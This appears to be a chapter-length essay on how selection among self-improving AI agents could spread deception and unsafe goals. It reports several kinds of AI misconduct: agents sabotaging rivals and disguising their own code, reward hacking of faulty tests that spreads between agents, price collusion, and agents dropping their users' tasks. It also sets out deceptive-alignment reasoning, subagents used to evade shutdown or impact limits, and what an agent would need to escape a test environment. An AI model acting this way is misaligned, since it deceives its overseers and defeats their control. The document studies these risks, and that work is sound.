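Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain how this could happen in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. If a search produces a program that is itself an optimiser, there is one objective that the search uses to score programs and another that the program uses to choose its actions.

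The search selects programs by their behaviour, so it can't distinguish two objectives that lead to the same behaviour in every test. In one of the paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A program that aims for light and a program that aims for button presses will both press the button as often as possible and get the same score. If somebody later disconnects the lamp, only the program that aims for light has a reason to stop.

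Hubinger and colleagues also give a rough model of when a search would favour optimisers. Suppose it has *P* units of effort to spend on *N* different situations. Building a program that can do *x* units of searching for itself in each situation costs *f*(*x*), and the rest goes on tuning the program in advance. The total effort applied to each situation is

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

If each unit of *x* uses up 50 units of tuning, then with 10 situations each one loses 5 units of tuning to gain 1. With 100 situations, each loses only half a unit for the same gain, so the optimiser does better. Varied tasks therefore favour programs that work out what to do for themselves.

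For the Darwin Gödel Machine, this hardly matters, because a language model can already plan towards whatever goal its prompt gives it. AlphaEvolve often produces optimisers too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mainly used a mode in which the evolved programs were search algorithms. But there the user had asked for a search algorithm and written down what it should look for, whereas Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with objectives that nobody specified.

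If the model's weights are frozen, the search could add an unwanted aim only through code and prompts. People can read both, so such an aim is easier to find than one in the weights, the case that most concerns Hubinger and colleagues. It becomes harder to find as thousands of edits accumulate, and reading the code and prompts would not reveal an aim that the model already had.

An agent might also behave well under testing because it has worked out that it is under selection. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it:

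- The agent's objective extends beyond the current round of training.
- The agent has some idea of what the selection process rewards.
- The agent expects the threat of modification to end.

In one example, an agent wants to reach corner B of a grid, but its designers want it to reach corner A. It gets five attempts, and the designers correct it only after the first two. If it goes straight to B, they correct it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, it can go to B on the other three.

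The Hyperagents set-up provides some of the information such an agent would need. The part that designs new agents receives earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left, which help it plan improvements but also indicate what earns a high score and when the search will stop. It would also need an aim that extends beyond the search, which the set-up does not give it.

### What it would take to outlast the search

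Most candidates stop running when their evaluation ends. Zhang, Hu and their team kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and did not deploy the agents it found. For an agent with an unwanted aim to continue, it would need:

- a way out of the test environment;
- a model and a computer to run on;
- files that carry the aim with them;
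- someone or something to restart it or copy it.

An agent could get out by escaping, but ordinary deployment provides everything on the list. A company that runs a search wants to use the winning agent, so it supplies the model, pays for the servers, keeps backups and perhaps starts the next search from that agent. The harness can also survive a change of model, as the transfer results show. An unwanted aim written into the harness could therefore last for years without the agent copying itself, as long as the aim did not hurt performance enough for anyone to investigate.

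### Harris's tree of programs

Harris models many generations of AI systems, each designing the next, as an infinite branching tree of programs. In this model, the process never returns to an earlier program, whereas a later DNA mutation can reverse an earlier one.

Two quantities drive the model. *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* proposes program *n* as its successor. It depends only on the program, and people can't set it. The fitness *f*ₘ is the computing power that people give to *m*'s successors. If *y*ₘ is the amount of program *m* in the population, then

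next generation's *y*ₙ = sum over *m* of *Q*ₙₘ*f*ₘ*y*ₘ

People can starve a design of computing power, but they can't make a program propose a better one.

A program's long-term success depends on its lineage exponent, which is its average growth factor per generation over the long run. For a lineage that starts with one unit of the program and has size *Z*(*s*) after *s* generations, the exponent is the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows, if that limit exists.

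Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and its descendants each have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 0.5 and its descendants each have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is six times as large as B's. B's lineage overtakes A's in the seventh generation and is more than a thousand times as large after 30. The lineage exponents are 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B, and the programs' own fitness doesn't affect them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly evaluates an agent by its descendants.

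A program's lineage exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because their growth counts as part of its own. So if every program has a lineage exponent, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

### Why fitness need not rise

Harris's simplest counterexample is a single lineage of programs, each of which proposes exactly one successor, slightly less fit than itself. Fitness can approach zero, and selection can't prevent the decline because there is only one candidate at each step.

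Keeping good designs prevents this. Harris assumes that every program has some minimum chance, η (eta), of proposing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. He also assumes that fitness has an upper limit. Under these assumptions, average fitness converges to *f*\*, the highest fitness that the population can reach or approach arbitrarily closely.

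If *f*\* = 2 and η = 0.1, an unlocked program can have a fitness of up to 2, but at least a tenth of its successors are locked, so the unlocked part of its lineage grows by a factor of at most 1.8 every generation. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1.9 grow by a factor of 1.9. After 100 generations, the ratio of locked copies to unlocked programs has grown by a factor of more than 200. The same argument works for any fitness between 1.9 and 2, so the average fitness moves towards 2.

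Copying a file exactly is easy, so the locking condition is realistic for software. But under the theorem, the locked copies take over, and since they never propose anything new, a shrinking share of the population does all the designing.

The upper limit on fitness also matters because, without it, a new program can be so successful that it outcompetes every earlier locked copy, even if most of its own successors are useless. Programs with zero fitness can then continue to make up nearly 90% of the population when η is 0.1.

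Convergence also does not guarantee safety. Almost all programs end up near the maximum, but if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the tiny share that do not might be enough. The theorem describes what happens after unlimited time. A coding agent can go through 80 rounds of changes in two weeks, but a company that trains a few large models a year would need decades for 100 generations.

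### Why deception spreads when it pays

To study deception, Harris models fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from fooling the people who allocate computing power. He assumes the two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors.

Under the locking condition, average total fitness converges to its maximum, which is the highest reachable capability part plus the highest reachable deception part. Neither part can exceed its own maximum, so the total can reach its maximum only if both parts reach theirs.

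Suppose capability adds 1.0 or 1.4 to fitness, and deception adds 0 or 0.3. The four resulting types start out equally common and copy themselves exactly.

| Type | Fitness | Start | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable, honest | 1.0 | 25% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| Less capable, deceptive | 1.3 | 25% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| More capable, honest | 1.4 | 25% | 11.8% | 2.0% |
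| More capable, deceptive | 1.7 | 25% | 82.2% | 97.5% |

Nearly all the programs are now the more capable kind, which would please an evaluator who looked only at capability. Deception has spread along with capability, although it adds less to fitness and does nothing useful.

The result depends on deception being an advantage on average. Suppose evaluators catch some deceptive programs each generation and give them no computing power. If they catch more than about 18%, the more capable deceptive type loses its advantage over its honest rival, because 1.7 × 0.82 ≈ 1.4. For the less capable deceptive type, the threshold is about 23%. A more capable program loses more when caught because it would otherwise have received more computing power. But capable programs are probably also harder to catch, which Harris's assumption of independence leaves out.

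Harris accepts that programs could still game the automated scoring he suggests. With the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, an automatic check failed because the markers were missing, and no human judged the score.

### How well the assumptions hold

Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Some of its assumptions already fail in the coding agents of 2026.

The model has no communication between AIs and no mixing of lineages, but the Mendel Gödel Machine has both in a limited form. When one agent fails a task that an agent from another lineage has solved, the first agent studies the successful attempt and adapts the approach to its own code. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) lists another system, Group-Evolving Agents, that crosses different branches of the search.

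This weakens the conclusion that inferior branches disappear, because a branch's techniques can survive in other branches after it dies out. If the successful agent had gamed the test, the failing agent could learn to do the same from the comparison. Deception could then spread faster than in Harris's model, where each lineage has to discover it separately.

Programs in the model also can't change how they design successors in response to other programs or to people. Hyperagents can, since they have access to the whole archive and its test results. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which "Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search" also describes, a reviewing agent evolves with the coding agent and influences the search. The standard for a good design can therefore change as the population changes, while Harris's results require each program to have a fixed fitness. An agent that knew how its evaluators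 had reacted to earlier agents could design successors to suit them, which would make deception more likely than under blind proposals.

Harris's assumption that people control the computing power has held up better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that people still chose the goals. In one study, Claude agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the models, while two human researchers closed 23%. People picked the problem and the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.

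But control over computing power protects people only as far as they understand what they allocate it to. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it, and an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes. If people allocate computing power on an AI reviewer's advice, fooling the reviewer raises fitness just as fooling a person does.

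The assumption fails completely for agents that obtain their own computing power. Guan's worm used the processors of the machines it broke into, and no person decided how much computing power each copy should get. Harris's equation could still describe such a population, but fitness would depend on how well a program captured and kept machines.

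## Whether subagents keep the goals of the agent that made them

In Harris's model, a program can propose successors that have little in common with it. An agent with a goal has a reason to avoid this, because a successor with a different goal will probably do less for the original one. Goal stability is the degree to which copies, subagents and successors keep the goals of the agent that made them. In theory, agents should seek goal stability but will find it hard to guarantee. In experiments, even agents with identical weights have ended up working against each other.

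### Why an agent would want its goals to last

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal-directed agent will try to preserve its goals. The agent judges every option by its current goals, including the option of changing them. A page on Omohundro's website, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot that resists any attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. For the same reason, it would rather build a second chess robot than one that enjoys both games.

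The page allows for exceptions. A system that has run out of money might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might prefer a partial change of goals to destruction. A parent agent could make a similar trade-off, since a subagent that shares most of its goal and works ten times as fast may be more useful to it than an exact copy.

The argument assumes that the agent has a lasting goal. An agent built on a language model gets much of its goal from a prompt. When it starts a subagent to search a database, it has little reason to care what the subagent values as long as the search gets done. The argument applies better to subagents that will run for a long time without supervision.

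### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that wants loyal successors must also be able to recognise them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) whether an agent could approve a successor of the same design, which could then approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor. According to the LessWrong topic page *tiling agents*, trust in this setting means a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true.

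In the simplest version, parent and child reason in the same formal system, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. Each takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action achieves the goal. Before building the child, the parent therefore needs a proof that building it achieves the goal:

1. The parent can't work out all the child's actions in advance. If it could, it would hardly need the child.
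2. It does know the child's rule. It can therefore prove that the child will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
3. To conclude that the action really does achieve the goal, the parent needs a further principle: if T proves a statement, the statement is true.
4. The parent reasons in T, so T would have to prove this principle about itself.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the principle. Write □S for "T proves S". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □S → S, then T proves S. A system that proved the principle, □S → S, for every statement S would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 = 1 and that any given action achieves the goal.

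The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if T proves L, then S". Any system that can express basic arithmetic contains such sentences.

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Putting the two together, T proves S.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so T proves □L → □S.
3. By assumption, T proves □S → S. It therefore proves □L → S.
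4. But □L → S is exactly what L means, so T proves L.
5. T then proves □L as well, and from step 3 it follows that T proves S.

The obstacle applies even to an exact copy. The parent could confirm that every byte of the child's files matches its own and still have no proof that the child's conclusions will be true. The parent has the same problem with its own future self, whose decisions will rest on proofs it hasn't found yet.

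One way around this is to use a hierarchy of formal systems. T₁ is a base system, T₀, plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ is T₁ plus the same principle about T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₅ can then trust a child that reasons in T₄.

Each generation loses one level of trust, so every child has to reason in a weaker system than its parent. An agent at T₀ can't approve even a successor as strong as itself. A lineage that started at T₁₀₀ and redesigned itself daily would run out of levels in just over three months. Starting at a higher level only postpones this. Later descendants can prove less than earlier ones, even though they should be more capable.

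Schemes in which trust never runs out can also fail through what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. The agent can leave the job to a successor it trusts. If each successor does the same, nobody ever presses the button.

Later researchers tried replacing proof with probability. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a system can consistently hold beliefs about its own probabilities with an arbitrarily small error. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, learns in the long run to trust its future beliefs. Given that its later probability for a claim will be at least 90%, its current probability is already at least about 90%. Neither result by itself gives a parent agent grounds to trust a different and more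 capable child. The LessWrong page lists 2018 attempts to build tiling agents from probabilities and from logical inductors.

### Trust without proof

The Löbian obstacle does not stop the agents in the experiments so far, because they act without waiting for a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewritten agent on coding tasks, and an agent that copies its files can compare checksums. The obstacle matters to anyone who wants a mathematical guarantee that covers an unlimited series of redesigns.

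Evidence from tests also becomes weaker over many generations. If each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving a goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 redesigns. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. Errors accumulate this way when each generation treats its own version of the goal as the standard. An agent that keeps the original goal file and checks every successor against it could correct only the drift that the check can detect.

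Even an exact copy of an agent's files can produce a different goal if the goal depends on which agent loads them. Suppose an agent's persona file contains the instruction "earn as much as possible for your own account." A copy of the agent has the same file but a different account, so the two compete for the same clients. If the file named one particular account instead, they would work together to earn money for it.

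### Safety limits that end with the parent

Even an agent that passes its own goals on to its subagents may have no reason to pass on the limits its designers put on it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) found this in *Corrigibility*, when they looked for a goal that would let people switch an agent off. They required, among other things, that the agent create subagents only if those subagents also obey shutdown commands.

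The simplest approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses a button. If the reward is too small, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues therefore examined an agent that is indifferent to the button. If nobody presses it, the agent gets its normal score. If somebody does, it gets a shutdown score plus a correction:

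correction = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

The agent then expects the same total score whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any of that score to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when told to, because the correction is fixed by then and shutting down earns the highest shutdown score available.

But the correction also removes any reason to build subagents that can be switched off. In the paper's example, the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose that software which halts the machines on command takes slightly longer to write than software which doesn't:

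| | Machines obey shutdown | Machines ignore shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score if nobody presses | 100 | 100.1 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction | 100 | 1,000,100.1 |
| Total if somebody presses | 100 | 100.1 |

The agent prefers the machines that ignore the command because they score 0.1 more whether or not anyone presses the button. A larger penalty would not change this preference, since the correction would increase to match it.

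Soares and colleagues report that another version of indifference, by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles. They also point out that the requirements conflict. An agent that should pursue its normal goal and also make sure that its subagents can be stopped needs to know how much time and effort to spend on the second task. If there is no limit, it might check its subagents forever.

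Present-day agents don't maximise a formula like this, but carelessness could lead to the same result. An agent trying to finish a task quickly may start a subagent on a rented server without connecting it to the operator's off switch. The subagent then keeps running after the operator stops the parent.

Armstrong later made a related argument that an agent could use a subagent to evade limits on its impact. Some designs discourage an agent from gaining power by penalising changes in how much it could achieve. Suppose an agent's ability is 50 on some scale, and taking over extra servers would raise it to 80, for a penalty of 30. The agent instead builds a subagent with the same goal, which takes over the servers and ignores the parent's requests. The parent can still achieve only 50 by its own actions, so it incurs no penalty, but the extra servers still advance its goal. If the subagent's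 existence made the parent more powerful, the subagent could restrict the parent enough to cancel the increase.

Designers could count the subagent's power as the parent's, but they would then need a definition of "subagent" that covers everything the parent might set in motion, including scripts and hired people. Using a subagent to evade a limit on power also works only if the subagent keeps the parent's goals, because the parent gains nothing if the subagent uses the servers it controls for something else.

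### Identical copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of one model had incompatible goals. In each episode, three agents ran on the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. Each had instructions to convert the same Python program, on a fourth machine, into a different programming language from the other two. The agents started with no information about one another. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

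With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware but does not report that any agent started more copies of itself.

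The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended:

- With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended with one agent locking the others out, or never ended at all. Dozens were unresolved after four hours.
- With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most episodes were over within two hours. Some of the Mythos Preview agents locked the others out and then reversed this and agreed a truce.
- With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a solution.

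The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. Some Mythos 5 agents also used force first, and Anthropic notes that the more capable models can do this faster.

Sharing weights didn't give these agents a shared goal. Their instructions determined what they worked for, and the shared weights mainly made them fight in similar ways. People wrote these instructions, but a parent agent could start the same kind of fight by carelessly giving two subagents incompatible tasks.

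The truces also show that goal stability and safety do not always go together. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. This was better than sabotage, but no user had agreed to the contest, and in one case the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. Asking a person to decide, as some agents did, would have ended the conflict without any agent choosing a new goal for itself.

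### A goal that nobody takes charge of

Agents can also fail to carry out a goal they share. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder, much as a parent agent instructs subagents.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both goals, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal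 the agents would sacrifice.

With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Better models didn't always make worse teams, though. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

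Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it if they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task. This figure warrants some caution because the Claude model that labelled the behaviours from transcripts already knew each run's final score, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

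Having the coders review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to give one coder the authority to change any part of the system to make it safer. This suggests that telling every subagent about a goal may not be enough, and that at least one of them has to be responsible for the combined result.

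A subagent that sees only a harmless-looking piece of a task can serve a goal it would refuse if it saw the whole, and people can exploit this deliberately. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a hacking group that got around Claude's safeguards by splitting its campaign among subagents. A parent agent with a harmful goal may therefore not need subagents that share it.

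### Habits that spread between agents

Goals and habits can also pass between agents that did not create one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

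Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, marked "accepted" if the code had passed the tests. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when this record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

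Agents were also more likely to cheat when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, though this depended heavily on the model. With no accepted cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and with one, 96% did. For GPT-4.1 the two rates were 9% and 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

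Catching the cheats only partly prevented more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did when the record marked it as accepted.

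Whether an agent passes on the habit of cheating is important for evolution. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be chance. The habit seems to depend mostly on what is in the agent's prompt. A subagent that starts with a fresh prompt would largely avoid it, but a copy that loads its parent's whole conversation might inherit it.

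Cheating also spread when Vaid connected 256 agents in a network, where each saw the code of six neighbours and one agent always cheated by design. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Not all of this was imitation, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not persist.

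Training can pass on traits more permanently, and through data in which nobody can see them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on these sequences, which never mentioned owls. The student, a version of GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

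Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to misbehave, had it write number sequences, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the rest gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect occurs only when the student trains on the teacher's output and the two models have the same, or closely matched, starting weights. Showing the student the same sequences in a prompt did not transfer the trait. The team proved mathematically that if a student starts from the weights its teacher had before acquiring the trait, one small enough training step on the teacher's output will not move the student away from the teacher, and will generally move it closer, whatever the output is about.

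Most subagents run on the parent's model but receive instructions instead of training, so they meet only the second condition. A lineage that copied its weights and fine-tuned each copy on its parent's writing would meet both. Hintze listed this way of reproducing but did not test it. Such a lineage could inherit traits without the parent or an inspector reading the training texts detecting them. The effect would also preserve good traits, such as honesty.

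### When stable goals lower the risk and when they raise it

If the first agent has acceptable goals and respects its limits, goal stability lowers the risk. It prevents the slow loss of traits that selection doesn't maintain, such as the rule about asking the owner before spending money. It also reduces the effect of selection, because agents with the same goals differ less in ways that could spread. Finally, it makes a test of one agent good evidence about others in similar situations.

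If the first agent has a harmful goal and its copies keep it, the copies have a reason to help one another. They might also reason similarly enough to settle on the same harmful plan without discussing it. In one experiment, Anthropic had between three and eight Claude agents compete as sellers. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they still matched each other's prices to the penny. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code.

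Similarity also weakens checks that rely on a second opinion. Suppose five reviewers each miss a certain kind of sabotage 10% of the time. All five will miss it once in 100,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot. Copies that share the saboteur's goal might let it through every time.

The harm that goal stability does also depends on how many agents it would take to cause the damage. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has a dangerous goal. If a company runs 1,000 exact copies of one agent, there is a 99% chance that none are dangerous and a 1% chance that all are. If it runs 1,000 agents whose goals vary independently, some will almost certainly be dangerous, probably about ten. The average number of dangerous agents is ten in both cases. The copies are much safer if a single agent could do the damage, for instance by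 leaking a weight file. The varied group is safer if the damage would take hundreds of agents working together, because ten dangerous agents would be outnumbered by 990 that might notice and report them.

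## The case that selection favours dangerous agents

A company could give all its agents acceptable goals and still end up with a dangerous population if the few that cut corners leave more copies than the rest. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that something similar will probably happen to AI as a whole. In 2026 the dispute about this claim reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

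### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution, because they differ, some do better than others, and developers build on the successful ones.
2. Competition between companies, and between armed forces, will weaken people's control over which systems survive.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
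4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks expects people to give up control gradually. A firm might check its agent's work carefully at first, find nothing to correct for a year, and then drop the checks to save money. The rules that firms give their agents may weaken too. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of a law-abiding agent plus some illegal ones, so it will generally do better, and rival firms will copy it. In slides for a course on machine learning safety, Hendrycks (2024) calls some misalignment (a mismatch between what a system does and what people want) "inevitable given natural selection".

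"Selfish" is used here as a technical term for any behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes over a clerk's job often is too. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming than it sounds. The argument supports a warning about catastrophe only if selection specifically favours deception, resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of power.

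### Degrees of Darwinism

The easiest premise to defend is that AI will meet the conditions for evolution. Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania argues that cloud platforms, open-source software and cryptocurrency incentives already supply replication, variation and differences in fitness.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that meeting Lewontin's conditions proves little, because populations can meet them to very different degrees. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which places each evolving population on several scales, such as how faithfully its members copy themselves and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Populations range from textbook cases of natural selection to marginal ones. Most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply at different rates but have no source of mutations.

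AI development differs from the textbook cases in at least three ways:

- Organisms mostly inherit traits from a few parents, but AI developers borrow from competitors all the time, so the lines of descent tangle.
- Organisms change in small steps, but engineers sometimes replace an entire design.
- Mutations occur without regard to their effects, but engineers can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich consider this the most important difference.

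Even so, a less Darwinian process isn't necessarily safer. Harmful traits can spread between lineages when agents borrow traits from one another, and foresight can speed up adaptation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations that adapt by selection alone, by passing on what individuals have learned, and by having agents generate and test variants of themselves. If learning is effective enough, populations whose agents test their own variants adapt fastest, and those that rely on selection alone adapt slowest.

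The premise is also more useful when applied to a particular system than to AI in general. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose asking whether each system can "become a lineage".

### Selection by people who know what they want

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but the breeder decides which animals have offspring, and breeders have often preferred docile ones. AI companies, regulators and customers likewise want obedient, helpful systems. When people select for such qualities, a trait can be selfish in the technical sense and still be harmless. For example, the genes for a poodle's fluffy coat spread because people like fluffy dogs, but this doesn't make poodles aggressive.

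Müller and colleagues challenged the comparison with farm breeding in "Evolvable AI" (PNAS, April 2026). They argued that farmers bred animals and plants for traits like the taste of milk or the size of a corn stalk, which have no effect on whether people stay in control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which is largely why people control other species. The paper's subtitle warns of a new "major transition in evolution". That is a large claim, since Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years.

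Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have improved for decades, far beyond any grandmaster, without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only output moves, while an agent can run commands on a computer. In the Fudan experiments, the more capable models copied themselves successfully more often. So the ability to escape control seems to grow with general competence, even if the inclination to escape does not.

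Hendrycks's second premise requires only that careful firms lose to careless ones, even if nobody wants a dangerous agent. Suppose dropping a human check saves a firm $10,000 a year but adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a failure. If the failure would cost the firm $5 million, its expected loss is $5,000 a year, so it profits from dropping the check. If the failure would also cost other people $45 million, the total expected loss is $50,000 a year, but the firm still profits because it bears only $5,000 of that.

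Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, and argue that fierce competition is not the same as blind selection. Competition can reward safety. Plane crashes are easy to see, and an airline whose planes crash loses passengers. The comparison works less well for harm that is hard to trace or that falls on people other than the customer.

### Buyers who reward harm

Müller and colleagues also point out that no single group controls how AIs are selected. AI companies may select for docility, while platforms select for engagement or for slipping past filters, and attackers select for skill at attacking. Boudry replies that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that AIs will all evolve in the same direction, just as thousands of breeders produced many kinds of dog. This is persuasive for traits that buyers disagree about. But a spammer, a scammer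 and a careless trader might all prefer an agent that is hard to shut down, so that trait could spread despite their different tastes.

An agent that harms others can be exactly what its buyer wanted. Suppose a firm buys a negotiating agent that bluffs suppliers out of money. The firm renews the licence, competitors buy the same product, and the developer builds the next version on it. Sometimes the agent harms the buyer too. Ulrich describes a scenario in which companion chatbots form emotional bonds with users and the users come to depend on them.

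Boudry accepts that such products would do harm, but compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies deliberately made addictive. He argues that the harm comes from human intentions and that calling it natural selection is misleading. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, similarly objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems, because people bear a different kind of responsibility for what they build than for what evolves. Both are right that people are to blame, but this doesn't change how much money the suppliers lose or how fast the negotiating agent spreads.

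Selection can also miss its target when everyone involved means well. In Lo and Zhao's model, each generation faces one of two conditions, and only agents that chose the action suited to it leave offspring. If one condition occurs with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share *p* of its agents prepares for it. When the share is *f* instead, the growth rate falls by

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

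Suppose *p* is 70%, but a faulty evaluation steers the agents towards 90%. The formula gives 0.154, so the lineage typically grows by about 14% less per generation than it could. If more variants are generated and tested, the lineage reaches the wrong target sooner, and its measured performance improves as it gets closer.

Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on real outcomes instead of scores. Hendrycks argues that natural selection is itself the danger. Both can be right, because selection on real outcomes favours whatever spreads, which helps people only if it is also what they want.

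### Whether selection favours selfishness

Boudry largely accepts the third premise for evolution in the wild. In an essay published on the website Human Progress, he describes cutthroat competition as the default. Altruism does evolve, mainly between relatives or individuals that can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either kind of altruism would protect people, since humans are not an AI's relatives and a far more capable AI would gain little from their favours.

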